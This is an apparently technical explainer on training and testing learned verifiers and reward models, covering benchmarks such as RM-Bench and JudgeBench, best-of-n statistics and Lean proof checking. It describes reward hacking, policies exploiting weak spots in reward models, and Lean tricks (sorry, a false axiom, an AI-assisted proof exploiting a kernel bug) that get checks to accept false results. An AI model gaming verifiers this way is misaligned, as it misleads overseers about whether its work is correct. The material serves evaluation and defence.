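Training on the human choice raises the score of the wrong answer, 5. Training on the correctness pair lowers that score relative to that of the correct answer, 6, but sets no threshold. Lambert notes that people often mistake a model trained on such pairs for a correctness classifier because of its labels, although it is an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The binary objective penalizes the 5 even though it already ranks below the 6, because its score of 0.4 implies a 60% chance of being correct. This objective pushes the score below zero, its built-in threshold. It can also use problems on which every answer is wrong, whereas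 correctness pairs need at least one correct and one wrong answer.

Cobbe and colleagues used the binary approach in 2021, with models of the GPT-3 generation. They first trained a generator on worked solutions, stopping after two passes because further training made its samples too alike. They then trained the verifier for one pass over the labeled samples. It was a copy of the language model that learned to predict correctness while still being trained to predict text, and it output a probability after every token. This version learned more slowly than one that predicted correctness only at the end of each solution, but it overfitted less and ended up more accurate. The loss was the squared error between the probability and the label, and switching to the logarithmic loss above made little difference.

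With enough training data, the verifier helped about as much as using a language model 30 times larger, but it gave no benefit on small training sets. Pairing a large generator with a small verifier worked much better than the reverse. The researchers suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse heuristics instead of checking the solution thoroughly.

*AceMath* compared the two kinds of correctness training on the same data, using each verifier to pick the best of eight solutions. At 72 billion parameters, average accuracy was 69.5% with Bradley–Terry training and 68.7% with binary training. At 7 billion, the gap was about half a point. The test favours Bradley–Terry somewhat, since the team had assembled the data for comparing solutions to the same problem, and picking the best of eight needs no threshold. A developer with correctness labels can therefore choose mainly by how the verifier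 will be used, training on pairs if it will rank solutions and with the binary objective if it will accept or reject them.

### Verifiers that write before they judge

A scalar reward model must score an answer without writing out any working. A generative verifier is a language model that writes out an assessment first, so it can redo Beth's sum. Lambert reproduces an early prompt for such a model. The prompt contains a question and two answers, with instructions to give a short explanation and ignore the answers' length and order. The model must end with A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie, so that a program can extract the verdict. Scoring each of several answers takes an extra step, such as a tournament of pairwise verdicts.

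Developers can prompt an existing language model to assess preference pairs, or train one with reinforcement learning. In training, the verifier is the policy. It reads a preference pair, writes several assessments, and receives a reward of 1 for each verdict that matches the label and 0 otherwise. GRPO then makes the successful assessments more likely. Researchers often call this RLVR because a program checks the verdict against the label. The check is exact, but the label may still be a human preference, so a verifier that correctly picks the 6 receives no reward if the judge chose the 5.

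The two-way choice creates a further problem, because a verifier that guesses is right half the time. If it guesses in each of 16 assessments of a pair, about eight verdicts will match the label. GRPO gives those eight an advantage of +1 and the rest −1, regardless of their reasoning. Over many pairs, the effect of lucky guesses averages out, but GRPO keeps reinforcing any habit that correlates with the labels, such as choosing the longer answer. Guessing succeeds far less often in arithmetic, where the answer could be any number.

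*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a correct verdict came with a poor critique. The share was 44% for one specialized verifier with 7 billion parameters, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On mathematics problems, by contrast, the models very rarely reached a right answer through invalid reasoning. The critique figures depend on a strict standard, which counted a critique as poor if it had too little in common with the one a human annotator wrote. A valid point that the annotator hadn't made could therefore count against it.

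*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a poor critique. A user had asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100, which the annotators took to mean characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the same answer as the human expert. The larger model, o3, noticed that the other answer broke the limit and left out the product's name, and its assessment matched three of the expert's four reasons. The assessment from o3-mini matched none of them, and praised the chosen answer for its emojis and its claim to be under 100 characters, without checking that claim. A policy trained against o3-mini could learn to include the claim and ignore the limit.

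### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

Both groups responded by training verifiers to give the reasons that people gave. They could do this because the annotators of HelpSteer3-Preference had justified each choice in writing. The method of Wang, Wang and colleagues, called RM-NLHF, works as follows:

- A reply in the wrong format earns −1, and a wrong verdict earns 0.
- A correct verdict earns 1, plus a bonus if the critique is similar enough to the human one.

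A second language model, GPT-5 mini, extracts the main points of both critiques and measures their overlap. The measure accounts for irrelevant points as well as missing ones, because rewarding coverage alone tended to cause reward hacking. The verifier became less accurate when it also received the bonus for wrong verdicts.

Most preference data has no written critiques, so Wang and colleagues trained another model on the pairs that had them and used it to predict the bonus for the rest. They had to keep updating this model during training because its accuracy fell as the verifier's writing changed. Using the bonus only on pairs with human critiques gave worse results than using no bonus.

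On seven sets of test comparisons, the bonus raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter verifier from 61.6% to 64.8% and made training take 26% longer. Scalar reward models of similar size did better, with the best at 68.7%. At larger sizes, a 32-billion-parameter RM-NLHF verifier reached 73.0%, compared with 71.8% for a 70-billion-parameter scalar model. These models had different training data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the format alone.

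The clearest evidence about correctness comes from best-of-n selection on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems with tests. The policy solved 77.1% of the problems without selection. When a verifier trained only on verdicts chose one of two, four or eight programs, the figure fell to 76.3%, 75.8% and 75.0%. With the RM-NLHF verifier, it was 77.0%, 81.0% and 86.0%. On mathematics problems, both verifiers helped, and they differed by only 1.6 points at eight solutions.

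*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* describes a stricter reward that multiplies the score for reasons by the score for the verdict, so a correct verdict with no matching reason earns nothing. When the verifier was trained on verdicts alone, its agreement with human reasons declined. With the combined reward, agreement reached 37%, compared with 25% for verdicts alone, and the verifier became more accurate on two standard tests.

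Both methods still depend on human judges. If an annotator praised a program's clear layout and missed its bug, a verifier that does the same receives the full reward.

### What matters in training a code verifier

Labels from program tests avoid that dependence, and longer lists make guessing less likely to succeed. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) trained generative verifiers on lists of two to five programs, exactly one of which passed every test. A random pick succeeds 32% of the time. The verifier read the programs without running them, wrote its reasoning and chose one. Its reward was 1 for the correct program, 0 for any other and −1 for a reply in the wrong format.

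The full training recipe produced verifiers that picked the correct program in 44% of lists at 1.5 billion parameters, 65% at 7 billion and 81% at 14 billion, averaged over four test sets. The researchers then took away one ingredient at a time:

- **Long reasoning.** Verifiers trained to write short explanations scored 35%, 50% and 54%. The loss was 9 points for the smallest model and 26 for the largest.
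- **Fresh samples.** The full recipe trains on assessments that the verifier has just written. Training on a fixed collection of good and bad assessments cost 23 points at the smallest size, where the verifier often gave no readable verdict, but less than 7 at the largest.
- **Failed attempts.** Training only on assessments with the correct verdict cost about 13 points at every size.

For a large verifier, long reasoning therefore mattered most and fresh samples least. Fresh samples were also expensive. Each step of the full recipe cost about $37 at the largest size, compared with $7 for training on the fixed collection.

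The hardest lists contained wrong programs that passed 70% to 90% of their tests. The largest verifier's accuracy was 67% on these lists, compared with 88% on lists like those in its training data, where wrong programs failed at least half their tests. Training on the fixed collection gave similar accuracy on the hardest lists, at 68%, but verifiers with short explanations reached only 44%. Catching subtle bugs seems to require tracing through the program in detail.

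Venkatkrishna and colleagues also had 21 verifiers choose among 16 programs for each of 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Choosing at random solved 15.6% of the problems. Running the programs against the tests, which found a correct one whenever there was one, solved 26.2%. The verifiers solved between 16.6% and 24.8%, so the best one achieved almost nine tenths of the possible improvement over random choice without running any code.

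### When the more accurate judge trains a worse policy

Long reasoning made verifiers better at choosing among existing answers, but a judge used in training also has to keep working as the policy changes in response to it. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested this in creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on Reddit votes for stories and treated its preferences as the reference. Smaller judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, learned to imitate it. Some gave only a verdict, while others were trained with reinforcement learning and reasoned before giving one.

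On the same human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often than the verdict-only judges at every size. But when the judges were used to train policies, the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings, according to the reference. The average advantage at each policy's best point was 126 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 67% of comparisons. The result was statistically clear in five of the eight settings.

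A judge could also be trained for too long. One reasoning judge agreed with the reference on 79.2% of pairs after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. Increasing the judge's size helped more reliably. In a fit across 16 settings, doubling it was associated with a gain of 136 Elo points for judges that gave only a verdict and 116 for those that reasoned. A larger judge could still help even when the current one was already bigger than the policy.

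These results have serious limitations. Reasoning itself may not explain them, because the two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format. The reference model also gave verdicts without reasoning, so it may have shared quirks with the winning judges. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different language model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the verdict-only side's story in 42, close to an even split. Creative writing has no right answers, so the experiment can't show which kind of judge would better preserve correctness. Highly rated policies could still be repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only side's best policy began with the same line.

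## Testing a learned verifier against known answers

Many problems in mathematics and code, unlike creative writing, have an answer key, so a developer can use them to measure how well a learned verifier tracks correctness. The developer samples many answers to each problem from a language model and runs an exact check to mark each answer right or wrong. The verifier scores the same answers without access to the marks. If it tracks correctness, right answers should score higher than wrong answers to the same problem.

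Suppose a policy writes 32 answers to one problem and the exact check accepts 12. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 12 × 20 = 240 pairs. Pairwise accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the right answer scores higher, and random scores would give 50% on average. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so the unknown constant in a Bradley–Terry model's scores cancels out. The developer can also use the same answers to test best-of-n, by picking the top-scoring answer to each problem and counting how often it is right.

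### How five tests choose their answers

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that follows this procedure closely, called PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) Correctness. The team took prompts from five benchmarks with exact checks, covering general knowledge, mathematics, graduate-level science, code and instruction following. Four language models each wrote 32 answers per prompt. The team then dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of a model's answers were right, partly because a rare right answer to a multiple-choice question may be a lucky guess. This left 2,555 prompts with 81,760 answers.

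All 32 answers to a prompt come from one model, so a verifier can't score well by recognizing a stronger model's style. The mistakes are also the model's own, as they would be during training. Length can still indicate which answer is correct. Frick and colleagues included a baseline that scores answers by verbosity alone. On code, it picked the right program in only 31% of pairs, so choosing the shorter program would have been right in about 69%. Only one of the 15 reward models and language-model judges in the same comparison did better than 69%.

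In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) looked for pairs of right and wrong answers that are hard to tell apart. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions on which it gave both right and wrong answers. They reasoned that a model that can't answer a question reliably will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Some answers failed the exact check only because of their formatting, which would have given judges a shortcut. The team therefore had a second language model grade the answers and removed those on which it disagreed with the check. The final set has 350 pairs, including 56 on mathematics and only 42 on code.

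JudgeBench presents each pair to a judge twice, in both orders, and counts contradictory verdicts as wrong. A judge that guesses independently each time is right on 25% of pairs. A reward model scores each answer separately, so order doesn't matter and guessing is right on 50% of pairs. A generative verifier can therefore score below 50% on JudgeBench without systematically preferring wrong answers.

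RewardMATH and RewardBench 2 add more wrong answers to each problem. RewardMATH takes its problems from MATH500, a set of 500, and has ten solutions for each. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) reports that these solutions came from 14 models. GPT-4 rewrote every correct solution, so a reward model that gives higher scores to GPT-4's style may have an advantage.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) pairs one right answer with three wrong ones on most of its 1,865 prompts. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased requests from real users, whereas most earlier tests reused prompts from public benchmarks, which a verifier may have been trained on. The team checked every answer to the 183 mathematics prompts by hand because automatic answer extraction was unreliable. For factual questions, two language models had to agree on whether an answer was accurate, so those labels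 are themselves the judgements of learned models.

The Ties part of RewardBench 2 uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if every right answer outscores every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones. In training, a large gap between the scores for "red" and "green" would push the policy towards one of them, though both are correct.

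| Test | Answers compared | Result of guessing | Who wrote the answers | A remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 32 per prompt, some right | 50% on pairs | One model per prompt | Length can reveal the label |
| JudgeBench | 1 right, 1 wrong | 50% for a reward model | GPT-4o | Few pairs on code |
| RM-Bench | 3 right, 3 wrong | 50% on pairs | Mostly GPT-4o | Varies only length and formatting |
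| RewardMATH | 1 right, 9 wrong | 10% | GPT-4 for the right one, various models for the rest | The right answer always has GPT-4's style |
| RewardBench 2 | Usually 1 right, 3 wrong | 25% | 20 models and some people | Exact checks cover only some domains |

### Style against substance

RM-Bench measures how far style sways a reward model. It has 1,327 prompts, of which 529 are on mathematics and 228 on code, according to *Patterning in Practice* (2026). For these two subjects, the developers sampled several answers from GPT-4o and kept one right and one wrong. GPT-4o then removed the Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold type, from each answer, and summarized the result. Each prompt therefore has a right and a wrong answer in three styles, which makes nine pairs:

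| | Wrong answer: short | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer: short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right answer: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right answer: detailed, with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the hard pairs, the wrong answer is the more elaborate one. A reward model that ignored correctness and always chose the more elaborate answer would score 100% on the easy pairs, 0% on the hard pairs and about 50% on the normal ones. It would average about 50%, the same as random guessing.

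*RM-Bench* gives an example about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics. A short, correct answer explains that the cat illustrates superposition, in which a system is in several states at once. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", a link between particles, makes the answer wrong. One reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer that added a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. The added clause raised the score 19 times as much as the error lowered it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these scores imply that a judge would prefer the correct answer to its one-word variant 50.2% of the time, and the longer wrong answer to the correct one 54.5% of the time.

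Explanations can hide errors in code as well. One RM-Bench prompt requires a function that rounds to the nearest integer and rounds halves away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15. The wrong program uses Python's built-in rounding, which turns 14.5 into 14. The detailed version of this answer also states, falsely, that the built-in function rounds halves away from zero, so a reader who trusts the explanation has no reason to test the code.

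In 2024, *RM-Bench* tested nearly 40 reward models. The best, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1%, helped by a score of 95.7% on safety prompts. On mathematics it scored 87.6% on easy pairs, 65.9% on normal pairs and 28.4% on hard pairs, and on hard code pairs it scored 30.7%. It could partly recognize correct mathematics when both answers had the same style, but when style conflicted with correctness, style usually had more influence on its scores.

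A reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena did worse, averaging 51.0% on mathematics and 50.0% on code. Although these averages are close to chance, its choices were far from random. It scored 88.1% on easy mathematics pairs, 50.9% on normal ones and 13.9% on hard ones, because it had learned to follow style and almost nothing about which solution was right.

A high score on hard pairs can also be misleading. Another reward model, trained on the Nectar data set, scored 63.6% on hard mathematics pairs but only 32.1% on easy ones and 47.8% on normal ones. It seems to have had the opposite bias, towards plainer answers. Normal accuracy and the gap between easy and hard accuracy are therefore more informative together than hard accuracy alone.

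Giving correctness its own score doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scores correctness and verbosity separately, but in mathematics and code its correctness scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. RM-Bench's matrix also misses some biases, such as the strong preference for code without any explanation that the paper reports in one reward model.

A judge may choose a wrong answer because it misses the error, or because it detects the error but gives more weight to something else. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes by having 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of answers, overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity, detail and correctness. After the researchers excluded two judges whose choices depended heavily on the order of the answers, judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons.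 Agreement on which final answer was more correct was only 66.0%, so some judges were missing errors.

How a judge weighted different attributes also mattered. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute ratings and fitted new weights to reference labels, which raised average agreement with held-out labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. In three of the data sets, most of the benefit came from the first 128 to 256 labels. A developer can therefore correct some of a judge's bias with relatively few labels, but new weights can't help if no attribute rating reflects the error.

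The same experiment shows how style can spoil a test. In the RM-Bench pairs the researchers used, right and wrong answers differed so clearly in style that several reweighted judges matched the labels almost perfectly. The full set of nine pairs guards against this because each style appears equally often among the right and wrong answers.

### Scores since 2024

Skywork-Reward-V2, trained on preference pairs that people and language models had checked, raised these scores sharply in 2025. Its main 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.5% on RM-Bench's hard pairs, 95.0% on the normal ones and 97.0% on the easy ones. The table compares it with its predecessor and with later results. The last two rows come from *Skill-RM* (2026), which describes a generative verifier built on the Qwen3.5 language models, and the other rows come from Liu and colleagues.

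| Verifier | RM-Bench, average | RM-Bench, hard | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (2024) | 64.7 | 49.3 | 62.5 | 62.9 | 71.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Qwen3-8B | 82.6 | 70.1 | 75.1 | 73.4 | 78.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Llama-3.1-8B | 92.8 | 86.5 | 83.4 | 80.0 | 84.1 |
| The same, experimental version with relabeled pairs | 96.0 | 93.5 | 87.2 | 83.4 | 86.5 |
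| Skill-RM, 27 billion parameters (2026) | 91.5 | – | – | 82.1 | 85.0 |
| Skill-RM, 122 billion parameters (2026) | 84.2 | – | – | 85.2 | 82.9 |

The models in the second and third rows used the same curated data and were similar in size, but the starting language model made a difference of 16 points on hard pairs. Better data therefore explains only part of the rise. Familiar problems may also contribute, since RM-Bench draws on public mathematics and programming sets that developers often use for training.

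Code remained a weakness for the main Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which picked the right program in 33 of JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs (78.6%). OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model that reasons before it answers, got all 42 right at its highest reasoning setting, 92.9% at medium and 83.3% at low. With only 42 pairs, the reward model's 95% interval is wide, roughly 64% to 88%, but o3-mini's lead at its highest setting is too large to explain by chance.

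On other subjects the reward model did as well or better. It scored 76.6% on JudgeBench's knowledge questions, compared with 67.5% for o3-mini at the highest setting, and it got one more of the 56 mathematics pairs right. Reasoning probably helps most when a judge has to trace what a program does, and less when it has to know a fact. In mathematics on RewardBench 2, however, Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 77.6%, below the 89.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge.

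The 2026 results in the table are not clearly better than these. The larger Skill-RM model has the table's highest JudgeBench score, 85.2%, but o3-mini had already averaged 86.2% at its highest setting in the tests by Liu and colleagues. The experimental Skywork-Reward-V2 model from 2025 scored higher than either Skill-RM model on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

### Why pairwise accuracy flatters a verifier

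A verifier with 80% pairwise accuracy may still fail to find the right answer among many. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring answer, and with many wrong answers, at least one is likely to have an unusually high score.

In a simple model, the scores of wrong answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of right answers follow one with mean $d$ and the same standard deviation. A right answer's score minus a wrong answer's score then has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so pairwise accuracy is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An accuracy of 80% means that $d$ is 1.19.

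If one answer in $n$ is right, it comes top only if it beats the other $n-1$. With $\varphi$ for the normal density, the probability is

$$P_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x-d)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

For $n=32$ and $d=1.19$, the right answer has a 22% chance of scoring higher than all 31 wrong ones. The highest wrong score averages 2.06, compared with 1.19 for the right answer. The chance is still much higher than $0.8^{31}$, or about 0.1%, because the 31 comparisons aren't independent. They all involve the same right answer, so if its score happens to be high, it is likely to win them all.

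| Pairwise accuracy | Right answer comes top of 4 | Top of 10 | Top of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 61% | 40% | 22% |
| 90% | 78% | 61% | 42% |
| 95% | 88% | 77% | 60% |

The table also helps compare scores across tests. A score of 30% on RewardMATH corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of a little over 70%. Similarly, leading models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, and part of that drop comes from having four answers instead of two.

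The verifier's success also depends on the share of answers that are correct. If 16 of the 32 answers are correct, the verifier with 80% pairwise accuracy picks a correct one 94% of the time. Best-of-n therefore looks most reliable on problems the policy could already solve half the time, and least reliable on hard problems, where picking a correct answer would help most.

Real scores may not be normally distributed. If a verifier has a systematic error, such as scoring polished answers too high, a few wrong answers can score far above the rest. These answers barely affect pairwise accuracy, but they often have the highest score among 32 candidates.

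Selection tests show how often a learned verifier misses a right answer that is among the candidates. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests an 8-billion-parameter reward model that produces a range of scores for each answer. On PPE Correctness, the model picked a right answer 51.2% of the time from two candidates and 57.6% from 32. An exact check would reach 100% with 32, because the test keeps only prompts with at least one right answer. Some other reward models in the comparison levelled off or got worse as the number of candidates grew. Liu and colleagues report that almost all Skywork-Reward-V2 models kept improving up to 32 candidates.

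A verifier can also abstain. When the diffusion reward model skipped the 30% of prompts on which its top two candidates were hardest to separate, its accuracy on the rest rose by 2.8 points on average, and by 6.2 points in mathematics. The gain shows that the model was more likely to be wrong when its top candidates were hard to separate, but most of its errors remained.

### Predicting results in selection and training

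Benchmark scores predict best-of-n results fairly well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to prompts from seven benchmarks, including mathematics, code and factual questions. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average accuracy of the answers they chose. This is unsurprising, since both tasks involve ranking a fixed set of answers.

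The evidence for reinforcement learning is weaker. *RM-Bench* compared the accuracy of four reward models with the results of policies trained against them using PPO, on mathematics, code and safety tasks. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), so chance could plausibly explain it. The comparison used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code, which may have affected the figure. The correlation for the original RewardBench was lower, at 0.21.

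Frick and colleagues trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model. They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on pairs of answers without a reinforcement-learning loop. Each reward model chose the preferred answers from 16 samples per prompt. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then voted on the trained policies' answers. Four of the nine policies received slightly lower ratings than the original model, though the differences were within the margin of error.

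Accuracy on human preference pairs predicted these ratings better than accuracy on correctness pairs, which makes sense because votes also reflect style. Among the correctness tests, mathematics was the best single predictor. On the preference pairs, a reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the ratings better than its average did. The team suggests this is because a policy can exploit any weak area during training. Among these nine reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with lower ratings.

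RewardBench scores probably no longer distinguished good reward models from better ones. Liu and colleagues studied 31 leading reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to over 90%, scores on seven newer tests did not consistently improve. Sixteen of the top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data. Another benchmark, RMB, covers 49 kinds of real-world task. *UXBench Pro* (2026) cites it as evidence that pairwise accuracy is only weakly related to how well a reward model works in practice.

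Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO against 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine benchmarks. Reward models with low scores on RewardBench 2 tended to produce worse policies, but higher scores stopped helping above a modest level. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies. These reward models had started from a different language model than the policy, such as Llama 3.1 Instruct, though both starting models came from the same base model. Policies were also worse when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues conclude that good benchmark accuracy is necessary for reinforcement learning but not sufficient. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe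 to their own starting model instead of using the published reward model.

Selection and training probably differ because best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged, while reinforcement learning moves it towards answers that the benchmark may not have included. The gap also limits what can be concluded about correctness from the experiment, because the nine benchmarks measured general ability as well as right answers.

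### A short test protocol

A quick way to rule out poor verifiers is to check how often they score a wrong answer above the known solution. Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested several reward models this way in *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, using a language model's answers to GSM8K problems. The best reward model scored a wrong answer above the known solution on 3.1% of problems. That figure seems to be a share of all problems, including those the language model got right. If the language model got a quarter of all problems wrong, the reward model scored about one in eight of the wrong answers above the known solution.

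A fuller test for a particular use takes six steps:

1. Collect at least 200 problems that resemble the intended use, have an exact check and are absent from the verifier's training data. Keep problems on which the policy is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and report the hardest of them separately.
2. Sample 32 answers to each problem from the policy that the verifier will judge, and mark them with the exact check. Read the "wrong" answers that the verifier scores highest, because some of them may be right answers in unusual notation.
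3. Calculate pairwise accuracy within each problem and average it over the problems. Then plot best-of-n accuracy from 1 to 32 answers, next to the results of a random choice and of the exact check.
4. Score the same answers by length alone, preferring the longest and then the shortest. If either rule comes close to the verifier, the test says little about correctness. Rewrite some right and wrong answers in short and detailed styles, run the exact check on them again, and compare the easy, normal and hard pairs.
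5. Report each subject separately, with its margin of error. With 200 problems, a best-of-n accuracy of 50% is uncertain by about 7 points either way.
6. Before using the verifier in reinforcement learning, do a short training run and measure the new policy with the exact check. Then sample fresh answers from that policy and repeat steps 2 to 4, since the verifier may rank them less accurately than the old ones.

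## Learned judgement and proof checking in formal mathematics

An answer key is enough to check the answer to Beth's cookie problem, but a mathematical proof has no final number to compare with a key. It is correct only if every step follows from what came before. A person or a language model has to judge this when the proof is in ordinary language, but a program can check it when the proof is in a formal language.

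Lean is a programming language and proof assistant widely used to write and check formal proofs. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs came with Lean versions, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen".

### What Lean's acceptance establishes

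In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of it is a term of that type. Checking a proof means checking that the term has the stated type, much as a compiler checks that a variable declared as a number holds a number. The part of Lean that does this is the kernel, which *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes as a program with only the machinery needed to build and check such terms. Beth's problem makes a very small theorem:

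```lean
theorem cookies : 4 * (2 * 12) / 16 = 6 := rfl
```

The statement stands between the colon and `:=`, and `rfl` is the proof. The term `rfl` proves that anything equals itself. The kernel computes the left side, gets 6, finds the same number on both sides and accepts. If the statement ended in 5, the kernel would reject `rfl`, however well the author had explained the sum. But there are three ways to get Lean to accept a theorem that ends in 5:

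```lean
-- A placeholder where the proof should be
theorem five_a : 4 * (2 * 12) / 16 = 5 := sorry

-- A false axiom
axiom dozen : 12 = 10
theorem five_b : 4 * (2 * 12) / 16 = 5 := absurd dozen (by decide)

-- A wrongly stated theorem
theorem five_c : 4 * (2 * 10) / 16 = 5 := rfl
```

The word `sorry` marks an unfinished proof. Lean fills the gap with an axiom called `sorryAx`, which "can be used to prove anything" according to the Lean Language Reference, and gives a warning. The second theorem depends on an axiom that its author added, which Lean accepts without proof. Since 12 = 10 contradicts arithmetic, every statement follows from it, including the second theorem.

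Both tricks are easy to detect with the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. It would show `sorryAx` for the first theorem and `dozen` for the second. A finished proof should depend on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

The third theorem passes this test because 80 divided by 16 is 5. But its author counted a dozen as ten, so the theorem doesn't describe Beth's cookies correctly. When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, but it may not be the intended one.

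The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious, because Lean files can run arbitrary code and change how Lean interprets a statement. For high-risk cases it recommends a tool called comparator. The user writes the statement in a trusted file, and comparator builds the proof in an isolated environment, replays it through Lean's kernel and confirms that it proves that statement. The user still has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel's code, comparator, the isolation and whoever wrote the statement.

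The kernel's code has had bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. It contained no `sorry` but exploited a kernel bug. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. The Lean developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

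The bug worked even against comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026). Nanoda, an independent version of the kernel, did not have this bug, but a proof could exploit it together with a separate bug in nanoda. The Lean Language Reference describes another invalid proof that got past both kernels through a single flaw. A second kernel therefore reduces the risk but does not remove it. Once developers find such a bug, however, they can fix it exactly and recheck old proofs, which is much harder to do with a learned judge's blind spot.

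A rejection from Lean is weaker evidence than an acceptance. The theorem may be false, but the author may also have written a sound argument in faulty Lean code.

### Judges of proofs in ordinary language

Most proofs are not written in Lean, so developers often ask a language model whether a proof is correct. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, found that the model's verdict depends heavily on the prompt. They tested Qwen3-30B with three prompts, each time taking the majority of five verdicts on each of 204 competition proofs, few of which were correct. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on about 3,000 human-graded proofs, rewarding it when its verdict matched the human one.

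They also tested the judge on solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. In the table, precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. Half the solutions to each problem had the right final answer, so a judge that relied on topic or the author's style would have a precision of about 50%.

| Qwen3-30B as judge | Proofs: precision | Proofs: true positive rate | Final answers: precision | Final answers: true positive rate |
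|---|---|---|---|---|
| General prompt | 18% | 99.9% | 58% | 75% |
| Strict prompt | 58% | 87% | 65% | 16% |
| Intermediate prompt | 23% | 99.96% | 60% | 67% |
| Intermediate prompt, after training | 54% | 95% | 63% | 17% |

With the general prompt, the judge accepted almost every correct proof, but more than four in five of the proofs it accepted were wrong. The strict prompt tripled precision but made the judge reject some correct proofs. Training brought results with the intermediate prompt close to those with the strict one and made the choice of prompt matter much less.

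On the final answers, however, training made the judge accept far fewer solutions, but those it accepted were hardly more likely to be right. The small gain in precision was within the variation between runs. Some rejections of solutions with correct answers may be justified, since a correct answer can rest on a flawed argument. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the judge became better calibrated and better at spotting faults of style, such as missing justifications, but not much better at the mathematics.

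The training data may have encouraged this, because it came from a collection in which the human labels were only about 90% accurate and superficial features were quite predictive of whether a proof was correct. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that accepted a proof only if it contained a row of three dashes and its problem did not contain the word "triangle". The rule was right on 65% of the test proofs, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. Language models often fail at geometry, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, separate sections with dashes.

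A stronger model could still fail as a judge when correct proofs were rare. The same researchers had GPT-5 judge 48 attempts by a weaker model at two very hard olympiad problems. All 48 were wrong. GPT-5 rejected 41 of them, which made it 85% accurate, but it accepted the other seven. Adding a reference solution to the prompt did not fix this, and neither did taking the majority of five verdicts.

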